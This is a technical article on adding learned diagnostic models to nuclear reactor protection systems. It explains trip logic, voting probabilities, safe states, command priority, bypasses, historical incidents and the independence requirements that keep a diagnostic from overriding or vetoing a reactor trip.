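# Machine-learning diagnostics in safety-critical control systems and the priority of the safe state

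## How a plant is controlled and protected

A learned diagnostic is a model fitted to data that infers the condition of a plant or its equipment from measurements. Engineers want such models in nuclear reactors and other hazardous plants because they can detect a leaking valve or a drifting sensor while each reading still looks normal. These plants already have a last automatic defence, the protection system, which detects a dangerous condition and brings the plant to a safe state, a condition in which the plant contains the hazard and can continue to do so. Designers built protection systems to work without a diagnosis, stopping the process when a measured quantity crosses a limit, whatever the cause. The problem is how to benefit from the model without making the protection system depend on it.

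### Control and protection

Two separate systems act on a reactor. The control system keeps it running by making constant small corrections that hold quantities such as temperature or pressure at a chosen value, called the setpoint. The protection system shuts the reactor down if the control system fails or meets a disturbance too large for it to correct. Such events are rare, so the protection system may do nothing visible for months.

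A pressurised-water reactor, for example, keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to prevent boiling. It does this with a pressuriser, a tank of water and steam connected to the cooling circuit. Heaters in the tank make steam, which raises the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses steam, which lowers it. According to the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the controller normally holds the pressure at 2235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, here about 154 bar). If the pressure falls to 2210 psig, backup heaters come on. If it rises to 2260 psig, the spray valves begin to open; they are fully open at 2310 psig, and relief valves let steam out at 2335 psig. The control system takes all of these actions. If the pressure reaches 2385 psig, the protection system trips the reactor. A trip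 automatically stops the hazardous process, in a reactor by rapidly inserting the control rods. The protection system also trips the reactor if the pressure falls to 1865 psig.

The operators can use a knob on the controller to set the pressure anywhere from 1700 to 2500 psig. The heaters and sprays then work around the new setpoint, but the high-pressure trip stays at 2385 psig. The protection circuits take their signal from the pressure transmitters upstream of the isolation amplifiers, which pass a copy of the signal to the control side and keep disturbances there from reaching the protection circuits. A controller mistakenly set to 2500 psig would therefore push the pressure towards the trip but could not change the pressure at which it occurs. The operators cannot block the high-pressure trip either.

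Control and protection also respond differently to their own faults, with control keeping the plant running and protection moving it towards a stop. *Control and safety computers in CANDU power stations* (Gilbert, 1985) describes the Canadian CANDU reactors, whose designers took up computer control early. Each commercial unit has two control computers running identical programs, and when checks find a fault in the first, the second takes over. The computers later added to the shutdown systems instead have a watchdog, a timer that sends a trip signal if the computer fails or finds a fault in itself.

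### From the sensor to the falling rods

The pressure may keep rising despite the sprays and relief valves. Four transmitters measure it, each at the start of its own channel, a chain from sensor to trip signal with separate cabling and power supply. In each channel, an electronic switch called a bistable compares the measured pressure with the trip setpoint of 2385 psig. The bistable puts out a steady voltage until the pressure reaches the setpoint, when its output drops to zero. The zero output is the channel's trip signal.

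Until then the voltage has kept two relays energized, one in each of two duplicate sets of logic, train A and train B. When the voltage is lost, both relays release, and each opens a contact in its train. The NRC manual explains that one channel alone has no further effect, because current can still flow through the remaining contacts. The path breaks only when a second channel drops out. This arrangement of contacts is the voting logic, the rule that turns channel signals into a trip, which here requires two out of four channels.

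The current through each train powers an undervoltage coil, which keeps a large circuit breaker closed only while it has power. The two breakers, one for each train, are in series on the supply to the rod drives, so opening either one cuts the supply. The drives hold the rods up with magnetic coils. When the current to these coils stops, all the rods fall into the core by gravity, where they absorb neutrons and shut down the chain reaction, as the NRC manual's chapter on rod control describes. A typical plant has 40 to 60 clusters of rods, according to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description* (RPS stands for reactor protection system).

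High pressure is one of sixteen representative trip signals in that description. Others come from neutron flux, coolant flow, the water level in the steam generators and the electrical supply to the coolant pumps. Nearly all are physical quantities, and hardly any identifies a fault. High pressure, for example, might result from a spray valve that fails to open or from a sudden loss of turbine load. The rods fall the same way in both cases, and the operators can work out the cause afterwards.

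### Why removing power causes the trip

Every step in that sequence is a loss of power: the bistable's output goes to zero, the relay and the breaker coil release, and the magnets lose their current. Engineers chose this design, called de-energise-to-trip, because of how electrical equipment tends to fail. The NRC manual gives loss of input power as the protection system's most likely mode of failure, and a cut cable or a blown fuse has the same effect on the circuit as a real trip signal. If the rods needed power to go in, a cut cable could leave the reactor running with its protection disabled and no outward sign of it. The drawback of the design is that some electrical faults shut down a healthy plant.

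De-energising does not prevent every failure, because a breaker can stick mechanically. In 1983 a reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to trip automatically on demand. According to the NRC's *Enhancement of the Reliability of Westinghouse Solid State Protection System*, the agency then required Westinghouse plants to automatically use a second release on the breakers, the shunt trip coil, which opens the breaker when energised. Each breaker can therefore be opened by cutting power to one release or by supplying power to the other.

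The principle also does not suit every safety function. After a trip, the fuel continues to give off heat, and the pumps that remove it need electricity. A power failure that drops the rods does not start these pumps. The emergency cooling logic therefore works the opposite way, by energising a master relay, which energises up to four more relays that start pumps and move valves.

### The arithmetic of voting

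Protection systems use voting because a channel can fail in two ways. Macsadiova, Sopira and Hlavac (2014), in *Relko Experience with Reliability Analyses of Safety Digital I&C*, distinguish active failures, in which a module's output changes although its input has not, from passive failures, in which the input changes but the output does not. An active failure can contribute to a false trip, when the plant does not need one, while a passive failure can contribute to a missed trip, when it does. A passive failure may also stay hidden until someone tests the equipment.

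Take four channels, and suppose that each has a probability p of failing to respond to a real demand, independently of the others. The vote needs two working channels, so a missed trip takes at least three failures. There are four ways for exactly three channels to fail and one way for all four to fail:

P(missed trip) = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

With p = 0.01 the result is 0.00000397, or about 4 in a million, against 1 in 100 for a single channel. For false trips, let q be the probability that a channel is giving a false trip signal at a given moment. Two such signals together are enough, and four channels make six pairs:

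P(false trip) = 6q²(1 − q)² + 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

With q = 0.01 this comes to about 0.0006. If p is also 0.01, the false-trip figure is about 150 times the missed-trip figure, so the rule favours stopping the plant. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because p measures failures per demand and q measures a share of time. Other voting rules give a different balance between false and missed trips.

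| Voting rule | Missed trip, p = 0.01 | False trip, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| One out of two, taken twice | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Two out of four | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes an arrangement called "one out of two, taken twice". Four sensors form two pairs, and a trip needs a signal from at least one sensor in each pair. This arrangement uses as many sensors as two out of four, but its probability of a missed trip is fifty times higher because two failures in the same pair are enough to prevent a trip.

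According to the same source, a plant has several channels so that one broken sensor does not shut it down and so that technicians can test the system while the reactor runs. When technicians test one of four channels, they normally put it into its tripped condition, so a trip then needs a response from only one of the other three. This lowers the probability of a missed trip from 4 in a million to 1 in a million and raises that of a false trip to about 0.03. If they bypassed the channel instead, removing it from the vote, a trip would need two of the other three, and the probability of a missed trip would rise to about 300 in a million.

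All of these figures assume that channels fail independently. CANDU plants have two complete shutdown systems, each with a two-out-of-three vote and a target of failing at most once in 1000 demands. Multiplying the two targets gives one joint failure in a million demands, but this is valid only if the systems fail independently. In their models of digital protection systems, Macsadiova and colleagues assume a probability of 0.00001 per demand for a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several redundant parts. This is more than twice the 0.000004 from the vote, and adding identical channels would do little to reduce it.

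### Defence in depth and safety classification

The protection system is one layer among several. Defence in depth provides successive levels of protection, so that when something fails at one level, another corrects or compensates for the failure before harm follows. The definition in *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), covers failures of organisations and human behaviour as well as equipment. There are five levels in the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). In outline, they are preventing failures, controlling disturbances, controlling accidents that the designers planned for, limiting severe accidents, and protecting people outside the plant. A trip can end a disturbance that control could not, and it is also among the first automatic actions in an accident.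 If pressure keeps climbing past the trip setpoint, spring-loaded safety valves open without any signal. The plant still needs the trip despite these other layers, as risk figures in the NRC manual show. Because the protection system is so reliable, its failure accounts for only 6.3% of the estimated core-damage risk at the Surry plant and 1.3% at Sequoyah. If the system never worked, the estimated risk would rise by a factor of 1300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah.

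Safety classification sorts functions and equipment by how much safety depends on them, and the class determines how strictly the owner must design, test and document each one. American practice mainly distinguishes safety-related from non-safety-related equipment. The reactor trip is safety-related, while ordinary process control is not. Independence is a separate requirement. *Vendor-Independent Design Requirements for a Boiling Water Reactor Safety System Upgrade* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned safety-related protection platform and a separate backup shutdown function. US rules require the backup to be fully independent of the platform but allow it to run on non-safety-related equipment. Classification depends largely on the list of events that the plant must withstand, and the NRC is revising how applicants draw up that list. In July 2026 it proposed defining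 these "design basis events" around credible, data-backed risks, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). The proposal would also let applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria within a licence application, without requesting a separate exemption. Those criteria include the American requirements for fail-safe behaviour and for the separation of control from protection, so both requirements may become more open to argument for new designs. The proposal would leave the licensing basis of operating reactors in place.

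### What a learned diagnostic is

An engineer chooses a trip setpoint, whereas a learned diagnostic's rule comes from training data recorded from the plant, similar plants or a simulator. Digital upgrades make such data much easier to obtain. The design by Hunton and colleagues would send much more data out of the safety systems for remote monitoring and analysis, so that staff can maintain equipment according to its actual condition.

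A classifier is a model that learns from labeled examples, such as an hour of data from normal running or from a failing pump. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each label a score based on new measurements. A classifier can identify a fault, which helps whoever has to repair it, but it can only choose among the labels it was trained on. Serious faults are rare, so many of the examples have to come from simulation.

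An anomaly detector can do without examples of faults, because it learns normal behaviour. A common method is to train a model to predict each measurement from the others. In use, the software compares every measured value xᵢ with its prediction x̂ᵢ, divides the difference by σᵢ, the usual size of such differences in healthy operation, and adds up the squares:

s = Σ ((xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) / σᵢ)²

When s exceeds a chosen detection threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The alarm means the measurements do not fit together as they normally do, but it does not by itself show the cause.

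Suppose a spray valve in the pressuriser leaks a little. The cool water lowers the pressure, the controller runs the heaters for longer, and the pressure stays at 2235 psig. No pressure alarm sounds, because the controller has compensated for the leak. A detector with heater power among its inputs could detect that heater power is too high for that pressure and spray position. But according to the NRC manual, many plants deliberately keep some backup heaters on, with the sprays partly open, to even out the boron concentration in the water. A detector trained at a plant that doesn't do this might well mistake the practice for a fault when used at one of those plants. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use.

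Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults, and no setting eliminates both errors as long as some healthy readings score higher than some faulty ones. A detector that scores the plant once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per decision produces about 30 false alarms a year. When faults are rare, most alarms can be false. If a fault is present in one hour out of 10,000, and the detector catches 99% of faulty hours while raising an alarm in 1% of healthy ones, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

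A fixed trip setpoint is also a threshold, with the same trade-off between errors, but people can state and check the whole rule. The setpoint limits a physical quantity, and engineers can tie the limit to an analysis of what the plant can withstand. A technician can feed a slowly changing test signal into the bistable and note the value at which a lamp goes out. An automatic tester checks the vote by running through every combination of tripped and untripped channels, which for four channels means sixteen combinations. Testers can't try every combination of fifty continuous measurements, so they test a learned diagnostic on a sample of cases and infer the rest. That inference is good only within the model's operating envelope, the range of conditions for which they have shown it to be safe and effective. Given measurements from outside that range, the model will usually still return a score,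 which may look no different from a reliable one.

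## What a safe state is, and what must not override it

Failsafe priority is the rule that a demand for the safe state takes effect regardless of any other system, diagnosis or command. To apply it, designers have to know which state is safe. This looks easy for a reactor trip, since the reactor is safer with its control rods in the core. But some valves have no position that is safe in every circumstance, and some protective actions do harm when nothing is wrong.

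### Defining the safe state

In the United States, General Design Criterion 23 governs how a protection system may fail. According to the text in CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 50*, the system must fail into a safe state or one that the designer has shown "to be acceptable on some other defined basis". The criterion covers disconnection, loss of energy such as electric power or instrument air, and harsh environments such as fire, steam or radiation.

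Criterion 23 concerns the protection equipment and does not define a safe state for the plant. In the trip circuits, the safe state is the same for both, because a dead channel counts as a vote to trip and enough dead channels drop the rods. Elsewhere the two safe states can differ, and the designer must then use the criterion's other option and show, for each function, why the resulting state is acceptable.

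A plant's safe state also has to last. US federal regulations (eCFR) require safety equipment to be able, among other things, to shut the reactor down and "maintain it in a safe shutdown condition". Maintaining that condition takes time and supplies, so an exact definition has to include both. A plant condition is safe for a stated period if every quantity that measures the hazard, such as fuel temperature or containment pressure, stays within its limit for the whole period, using only equipment and supplies that the safety analysis counts on. The same condition can therefore meet this definition for an hour but not for a day.

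### The heat that remains after a trip

The heat that the fuel gives off after a trip comes from radioactive fragments left by fission. A standard approximation gives this decay heat P as a fraction of the power P₀ before the trip:

P / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

Here t is the time since the trip and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a reactor that has produced 3400 MW of heat for a year, the formula gives about 217 MW one second after the trip, 37 MW after an hour and 16 MW after a day. At atmospheric pressure, 37 MW boils away about 16 kg of water every second. Dropping the rods therefore stops the chain reaction, but by itself it keeps the plant in a safe state for only a short time.

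The pumps that remove decay heat need electricity, so a loss of power is unsafe, and the American criteria protect the supply. Criterion 17 requires an on-site and an off-site electrical system, each able to keep the core cooled if the other fails. Two physically independent circuits must connect the plant to the grid, and one must be available within seconds of a loss-of-coolant accident. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three running reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the remaining power, and all three cores melted.

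A designer could make emergency cooling start whenever its signal circuit loses power, just as the trip does. A cut cable would then start the pumps, if they still had electricity, instead of leaving them idle. Whether this would be safer depends on how running the pumps affects a plant that doesn't need emergency cooling.

### A false actuation at Millstone 3

At 08:29 on 17 April 2005, Millstone 3, a pressurised-water reactor in Connecticut, was running at full power when train A of its protection logic signalled low pressure in a steam line, although the pressure was normal. The plant's owner traced the signal to a tin whisker, a hair-thin metal crystal that had grown on a circuit card and bridged two conductors. According to the NRC's *Millstone 3 Inadvertent Reactor Trip and Safety Injection* (2006), the false signal tripped the reactor, closed the main steam isolation valves and started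 train A of the emergency core cooling system.

All the rods went in. But the emergency pumps also began safety injection, forcing water into the cooling circuit as if it had broken, which it had not. By 08:40 the pressure had reached 2350 psia (about 2335 psig), and both relief valves on the pressuriser were opening and closing to limit it. The operators stopped the injection at 09:13, after 44 minutes. The relief valves then leaked an estimated 5.3 gallons (20 litres) a minute, within the permitted 10. Two other valves had leaked into the auxiliary building from the first minute or so, initially at about 60 gallons (230 litres) a minute. A turbine-driven pump that should have helped to feed the steam generators shut down about eight seconds after it began delivering water, but two motor-driven pumps kept working.

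The main danger was that the injection might continue. The NRC's analysts assumed that a pressuriser valve would then stay open, letting coolant escape as it would through a small broken pipe. They estimated the conditional core damage probability, which is the probability of core damage given that this event, with its accompanying failures, had already happened. If h is the probability that the operators fail to stop the injection, then

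P(core damage) = (1 − h) × 0.0000054 + h × 0.0011

The first figure is for an ordinary trip with the turbine-driven pump unavailable, and the second is for a small loss-of-coolant accident. With h = 0.002, the result is 7.6 in a million. An ordinary trip with all the feedwater pumps available accounts for about 1.9 of this, the failed pump adds 3.5, and the possibility of continued injection adds 2.2. A small loss of coolant is about 200 times as dangerous as the trip, so a 1-in-500 chance of causing one contributes nearly 30% of the total.

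The NRC gives a range of 2 to 16 in a million, obtained by varying h and the state of the feedwater pump. The result also depends on whether the operators later succeed in switching the plant to recirculating water that has collected in the containment sump. The analysts replaced their standard value for the chance of failure, 0.005, with the plant owner's estimate of 0.00011. With the standard value, the total would be 18 in a million, just above the range. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, but even the low end was above the threshold for the agency's database of accident precursors.

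The safe state depends on the situation. The rods are in both after a pipe break and in the case of Millstone that morning, but the injection pumps should be running after a pipe break and should have been off at Millstone. Criterion 3 applies similar reasoning to fire-fighting systems, which must be designed so that an unneeded discharge does not significantly impair safety equipment.

### Trains and aircraft

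A railway signal has a much simpler safe state. In a common arrangement, a small current through the rails holds a relay closed while the track ahead is clear. The wheels of a train divert the current, and a broken rail or dead battery interrupts it. In each case the relay opens and the signal shows red. A stopped train can usually stay where it is for hours without intervention, although a train on fire in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps moving.

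An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it reaches a lasting safe state only after landing. Until then some system or pilot has to keep controlling it, so designers can't make "off" the safe state for everything on board. They have to consider each function separately, including how it responds to a false input.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when an automatic system acts on a false sensor reading. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with no learned model. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The original version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed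 the nose down and the pilots repeatedly corrected it, until the aircraft crashed into the sea. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that interruption while MCAS was active, so pulling back, a natural reaction for pilots, no longer stopped the trim. They could still use the trim switches or cut power to the stabiliser motor, but they first had to work out what was happening. The redesign that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020 compares both sensors and turns MCAS off when they disagree. It also limits MCAS so that the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. With MCAS off, the aircraft handles slightly differently near a stall, but the pilots can still fly it. That resembles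 Criterion 23's other option, a failed state shown to be acceptable.

### Which command wins at the actuator

Once designers have identified the safe state, "priority" can mean four different things:

- a safety command beats a conflicting control command at the actuator
- a protective action, once begun, runs to completion
- bypasses are limited, visible and temporary
- the safety function does not wait for a diagnosis

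A plant can satisfy one of these while violating another. The main American standard is IEEE 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The clause numbers below are from the 1991 edition.

A control system and a protection system may share a pump. The control system might order it to stop because a tank is full, just as the protection system orders it to start. Under IEEE 603's clause on independence (5.6.3), failures in other systems, and the actions that follow from them, must not prevent the safety system from doing its job. The NRC staff's guidance on digital communications, DI&C-ISG-04 (2009), states more directly that a safety command that sends a component to its safe state must override all other commands.

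A priority module, a small logic device between the competing systems and the actuator, enforces this. The truth table below is for a simple module controlling an emergency cooling pump, assuming that running is the safe state. A 1 means the signal is present.

| Safety demand to run | Control command: start | Control command: stop | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Stays as it is |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Runs |
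| 0 | 0 | 1 | Stops |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Stays as it is |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Runs |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Runs |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Runs |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Runs |

When the safety demand is present, the control commands make no difference. A learned diagnostic that acted only through the control inputs could therefore start or stop the pump in normal running, but could not keep it off during an emergency. There are eight combinations of inputs, so a tester can try them all, as the NRC guidance calls for. In two of the rows, the result depends on what the pump was already doing, so the tests must also cover sequences of commands.

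Some priority modules rank commands by their source. Tyrväinen and Björkman (2024), in *Probabilistic risk model for digital I&C architecture*, analysed a simplified boiling-water reactor that an international group uses to compare risk models. Each of its priority modules takes commands from three sources, in descending order of priority: the primary protection system, a diverse protection system and a manual hard-wired backup. No command from the ordinary control system enters the module. Under this ranking, a false stop command from the primary system would override a correct start command from the diverse one. The NRC guidance instead ranks commands by their effect, giving lower priority to a command that only cancels a movement to the safe state.

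Ranking by effect works only where the safe direction is known. The NRC guidance gives the example of a containment isolation valve in an auxiliary feedwater line, which must be open in some accidents to cool the reactor and closed in others to isolate a leak. A fixed truth table cannot resolve that conflict without more information about the plant. A diagnosis could be most useful at such a valve, but could also do the most harm there if it is incorrect.

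The priority modules are also a bottleneck. In the same reference plant, each safety system has four of them, in two designs, and fails if three do not work. Using failure data invented for the exercise, Tyrväinen and Björkman calculate a probability of 0.78 in a million that faults in the modules' logic, output or rack disable a given system, and 0.0023 in a million that they disable all seven. Their more useful finding is that priority modules matter more to the failure of safety functions than any other instrumentation, because they have less redundancy and diversity than the systems that send them commands.

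A reactor trip does not need such a module. Once either trip breaker opens, the rod drives have no current, so a control command to withdraw the rods has no effect.

### Carrying a protective action through

A protective action often removes the signal that started it. Suppose low water level starts a pump. The signal disappears once the level rises above the setpoint, and if the pump then stops, the level may fall again. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) explains that an earlier IEEE standard, IEEE 279, included completion in its definition of a protective function. Clauses 5.2 and 7.3 of IEEE 603 require that a protective action, once started automatically or by hand, continue through its intended sequence to the end, and that an operator take a separate, deliberate action to return the equipment to normal.

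The usual means is a latch, a circuit that holds its own output on. If D is the demand, R the operator's reset and Q the latch's present output, all either true or false, a simple latch gives

next Q = D or (Q and not R)

Even a brief demand turns the output on, and it stays on until a reset, which works only once the demand has ended. The rods need no latch after the breakers open, because gravity completes their movement in a few seconds. The current returns only when someone closes the breakers again.

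Emergency cooling has no such natural end, so this simple latch would be a poor choice for it. If a faulty circuit kept D true, the operators could never stop the injection. Westinghouse designers therefore let operators reset safety injection after a short timer has run, even if the signal is still present. The reset also blocks further automatic starts until someone closes the trip breakers, so the operators become responsible for restarting the pumps if necessary. Letting operators stop injection can also do harm, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they cut back injection that the reactor needed.

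The operators at Millstone followed this order, acting before they diagnosed. The demand was false and only train A had started, but immediately after the trip they started train B by hand, so that both trains were injecting. They stopped the injection only later. The plant did not need the added water, but the operators could not be sure of that for the first few minutes.

### Bypasses and the protections disabled at Chernobyl

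A bypass deliberately removes a channel or a protective function from service, and plants cannot run without bypasses. To cool down a Westinghouse plant, for example, operators have to lower its pressure below the point at which safety injection would start. An interlock allows them to block the safety injection signal once the pressure is below about 1970 psig, and automatically removes the block if the pressure rises again. This block is an operating bypass, while a maintenance bypass takes equipment out of service for testing or repair.

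IEEE 603 sets separate rules for operating and maintenance bypasses. When plant conditions do not permit an operating bypass, the safety system must automatically prevent it or start the safety function (clause 6.6). If conditions change so that an active bypass is no longer permitted, the system must remove the bypass, restore the conditions that permit it or start the safety function. During a maintenance bypass, the remaining equipment must still be able to perform the safety function, with an exception for some one-out-of-two arrangements (clause 6.7). Criterion 21 similarly requires that the minimum redundancy remain when a channel is taken out of service, unless the designer can show acceptable reliability in another way.

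The standard also requires a continuous indication in the control room while any part of a safety system is bypassed for a reason other than normal operation (clause 5.8.3). The indication must come on automatically if staff expect to use the bypass more than once a year while the system is needed. These rules could easily apply to diagnostic software. If a model classified a pressure sensor as faulty and removed its channel from the vote, that would be a bypass, even if its designers called it data cleaning.

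Chernobyl is the best-known case of disabled protection, although the usual account of operators switching off the safety systems oversimplifies the accident. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power pumps until the emergency generators took over. They had isolated the emergency core cooling system the previous afternoon. The grid controller then delayed the test, and the reactor ran without emergency cooling for about 11 hours. Before the test, staff also blocked the trip that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped.

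The first international report on the accident, in 1986, relied on the Soviet account and mostly blamed the operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group revised that view in *The Chernobyl Accident: Updating of INSAG-1* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7. According to INSAG-7, the approved test programme included isolating the emergency cooling, and the plant's procedures allowed staff to block the turbine trip at such low power. The lack of emergency cooling did not cause the accident or change its course, but running the reactor for so long without it reflected a poor attitude to safety.

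INSAG-7 gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod moved in from its fully withdrawn position, the graphite first displaced water at the bottom of the core, which increased the reaction there. Most of the rods were almost fully out when an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40. The rods began to move in, power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds. No other system blocked the trip command, yet it did not lead to a safe state. If the turbine trip had been active, it would have inserted the same rods about 36 seconds earlier, with the core in much the same condition, so it may not have prevented the accident.

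The procedures at Chernobyl treated low power as a reason to relax protection, but this type of reactor was least stable at low power. An interlock that used low power as its condition would have allowed the same bypass. Automatic removal of bypasses helps only if designers base it on a quantity that tracks the hazard. One such quantity at Chernobyl was the reserve of control rods still in the core. The plant had a minimum value for this reserve but no automatic trip to enforce it.

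### Acting before anyone knows the cause

The last meaning of priority concerns when the protection system acts. Criterion 20 and clause 6.1 of IEEE 603 require automatic initiation, though IEEE 603 allows exceptions for manual actions that the designer can justify. Clause 6.4 requires the inputs to be, as far as is feasible and practical, direct measures of the quantities named in the plant's design basis. The equipment can then be as simple as a comparator for each measured limit. In the plant that Tyrväinen and Björkman analysed, six signals based on four quantities actuate all the safety systems: reactor water level, reactor pressure, containment pressure and the temperature of a pool that condenses steam. Low water level starts the emergency cooling pump whether the cause is a broken pipe, a stuck valve or a failed feedwater pump.

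These clauses do not forbid using a diagnosis, and "feasible and practical" leaves some room for calculated inputs. But a rule that trips the plant only when a limit is crossed and a diagnosis also confirms the danger would break the ordering, because it gives the diagnosis a veto, the power to block a trip that another signal would trigger. If the rule trips the plant when either a limit is crossed or the diagnosis finds danger, the diagnosis can add trips but cannot prevent one. This difference is the starting point for a formal test of any added signal.

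The Millstone analysis gives some idea of how much a veto might reduce reliability. The NRC assumed that the operators had hours to recognise that the injection was unnecessary, and still put their chance of failing at 1 in 500. If a trip had to wait for an equally reliable diagnosis, the probability of a missed trip would be at least 0.002. With the two-out-of-four vote alone and 1% channel failures, that probability is about 0.000004, or 500 times lower. The 1-in-500 figure is for people under high stress, and a good model might do better or worse. But to keep the protection system about as reliable as before, the model could miss no more than a few real demands in a million.

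Waiting for a diagnosis before tripping the plant would also use up time. A diagnosis normally becomes more certain as evidence accumulates, but pressure or temperature may keep rising in the meantime. There is usually more time after the trip, when diagnosis is important for deciding when to stop injection, which valve to close and whether the plant may restart.

### The American rules after the changes of 2026

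The design criteria cited here were still in force on 26 August 2026, when CustomsMobile last checked its copy. The NRC's July proposal would let applicants justify departures from the criteria without a separate exemption, but it would not reword any of the criteria discussed here. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* names only Criterion 28, on reactivity limits, for new wording. The agency expects to review the justification for a departure as it does now. Under the existing text, applicants can already depart from criteria that may be unnecessary or inappropriate for particular water-cooled plants, provided they identify and justify the departures.

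Comments on the proposal were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). It was apparently still pending on 28 October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under Executive Order 14300. The July proposal comes under the same order, as does the broad overhaul that gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reported on 11 September.

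The applicable IEEE standard depends on a plant's age. The NRC requires IEEE 603-1991 for applications filed since 13 May 1999. Plants with construction permits issued between 1971 and that date may follow either IEEE 279 or IEEE 603-1991, and older plants may keep to their original licensing basis. In December 2025 the agency proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, which has a new clause on common-cause failure, but it does not seem to have issued a final rule yet. Owners can already ask the NRC to approve an alternative to these standards if it provides an acceptable level of quality and safety.

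Developers of new reactors can also apply for a licence under Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors that the NRC finalised in March 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The introduction to the General Design Criteria refers to applications under Parts 50 and 52 but not Part 53, so developers who choose Part 53 may have to argue for the priority of the safe state from their own design criteria.

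## Independence between the diagnostic and the protection system

A learned diagnostic can interfere with a trip even if it has no part in the trip decision. Its computer needs data from the protection channels, and a cable that carries data out can also carry a short circuit or an unwanted message back in. Designers therefore keep the two systems independent physically, electrically, functionally and in their communications.

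### Four kinds of independence

Physical independence means separating equipment by distance or barriers so that a single fire or flood can't destroy all of it. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, set fire to the seal around a group of cables. The fire damaged more than 1600 cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling for Unit 1, because cables for redundant equipment ran through the same area. A diagnostic computer that reads four channels brings a cable from each into one room, so those cables also need separate routes.

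Electrical independence keeps a short circuit or stray voltage in one system from disturbing the other. If a technician connects mains voltage to the diagnostic computer by mistake, the pressure channel should still read correctly. IEEE Standard 384 (IEEE, 2018) gives criteria for physical separation and electrical isolation.

Independence in communication means that no outside message can stop, delay or alter the channel's work. An optical fibre isolates two computers electrically, but one can still flood the other with messages. In August 2006, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 shut the reactor down by hand after both recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core, stopped. The plant's owner blamed excessive traffic on the network that connected the pump controllers. Those controllers were not part of the protection system, but a protection computer on a shared network could fail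 in the same way.

Functional independence means that the channel can do its whole job without anything from outside. If software replaced a noisy pressure reading with the diagnostic's estimate before the bistable compared it with the setpoint, the trip would depend on that estimate, even if the cables, power supplies and message checks were all in order. DI&C-ISG-04, the NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2009), rules this out by stating that a channel should not depend on any information or resource from outside its own division, which is a set of safety equipment with its own power and cabling. The voting logic is an exception because it has to collect trip signals from several divisions.

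### Sending data out and receiving nothing back

Analog channels send data out through isolation amplifiers. Digital equipment can use an optical isolator, in which a light source transmits the data across an insulating gap to a detector, so no current can flow between the two sides.

A one-way data link has only a transmitter on the protection side and only a receiver on the diagnostic side, so it has no hardware that could carry a message back to the protection system. A firewall gives weaker assurance because it depends on software settings, and a mistake in those settings can open a return path.

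The drawback is that the diagnostic computer can't acknowledge a message or ask for a lost one again. Under the 2009 guidance, safety equipment sends a fixed set of data at regular intervals, whether or not anything has changed, so a later message soon replaces a lost one. The diagnostic also needs a time stamp or counter to detect when messages stop. Otherwise it may keep analysing the last value it received, such as 2235 psig, as if the pressure were holding steady.

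Sending data also takes computing time, which could delay a trip. The NRC guidance therefore divides the work between two processors:

1. The function processor reads the sensor, compares the value with the setpoint and sets the trip output.
2. It writes a copy of the data into a memory that both processors can reach.
3. The communications processor reads the copy and deals with the network.

The function processor never waits for a reply and accepts no interruptions from outside its division. It also has precedence when both processors need the shared memory. Designers must still allow for the longest possible delay at each use of the memory. If the trip calculation takes time t, and the processor uses the memory n times with a worst-case access time a and a worst-case wait w, then the longest cycle is

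T = t + n(a + w)

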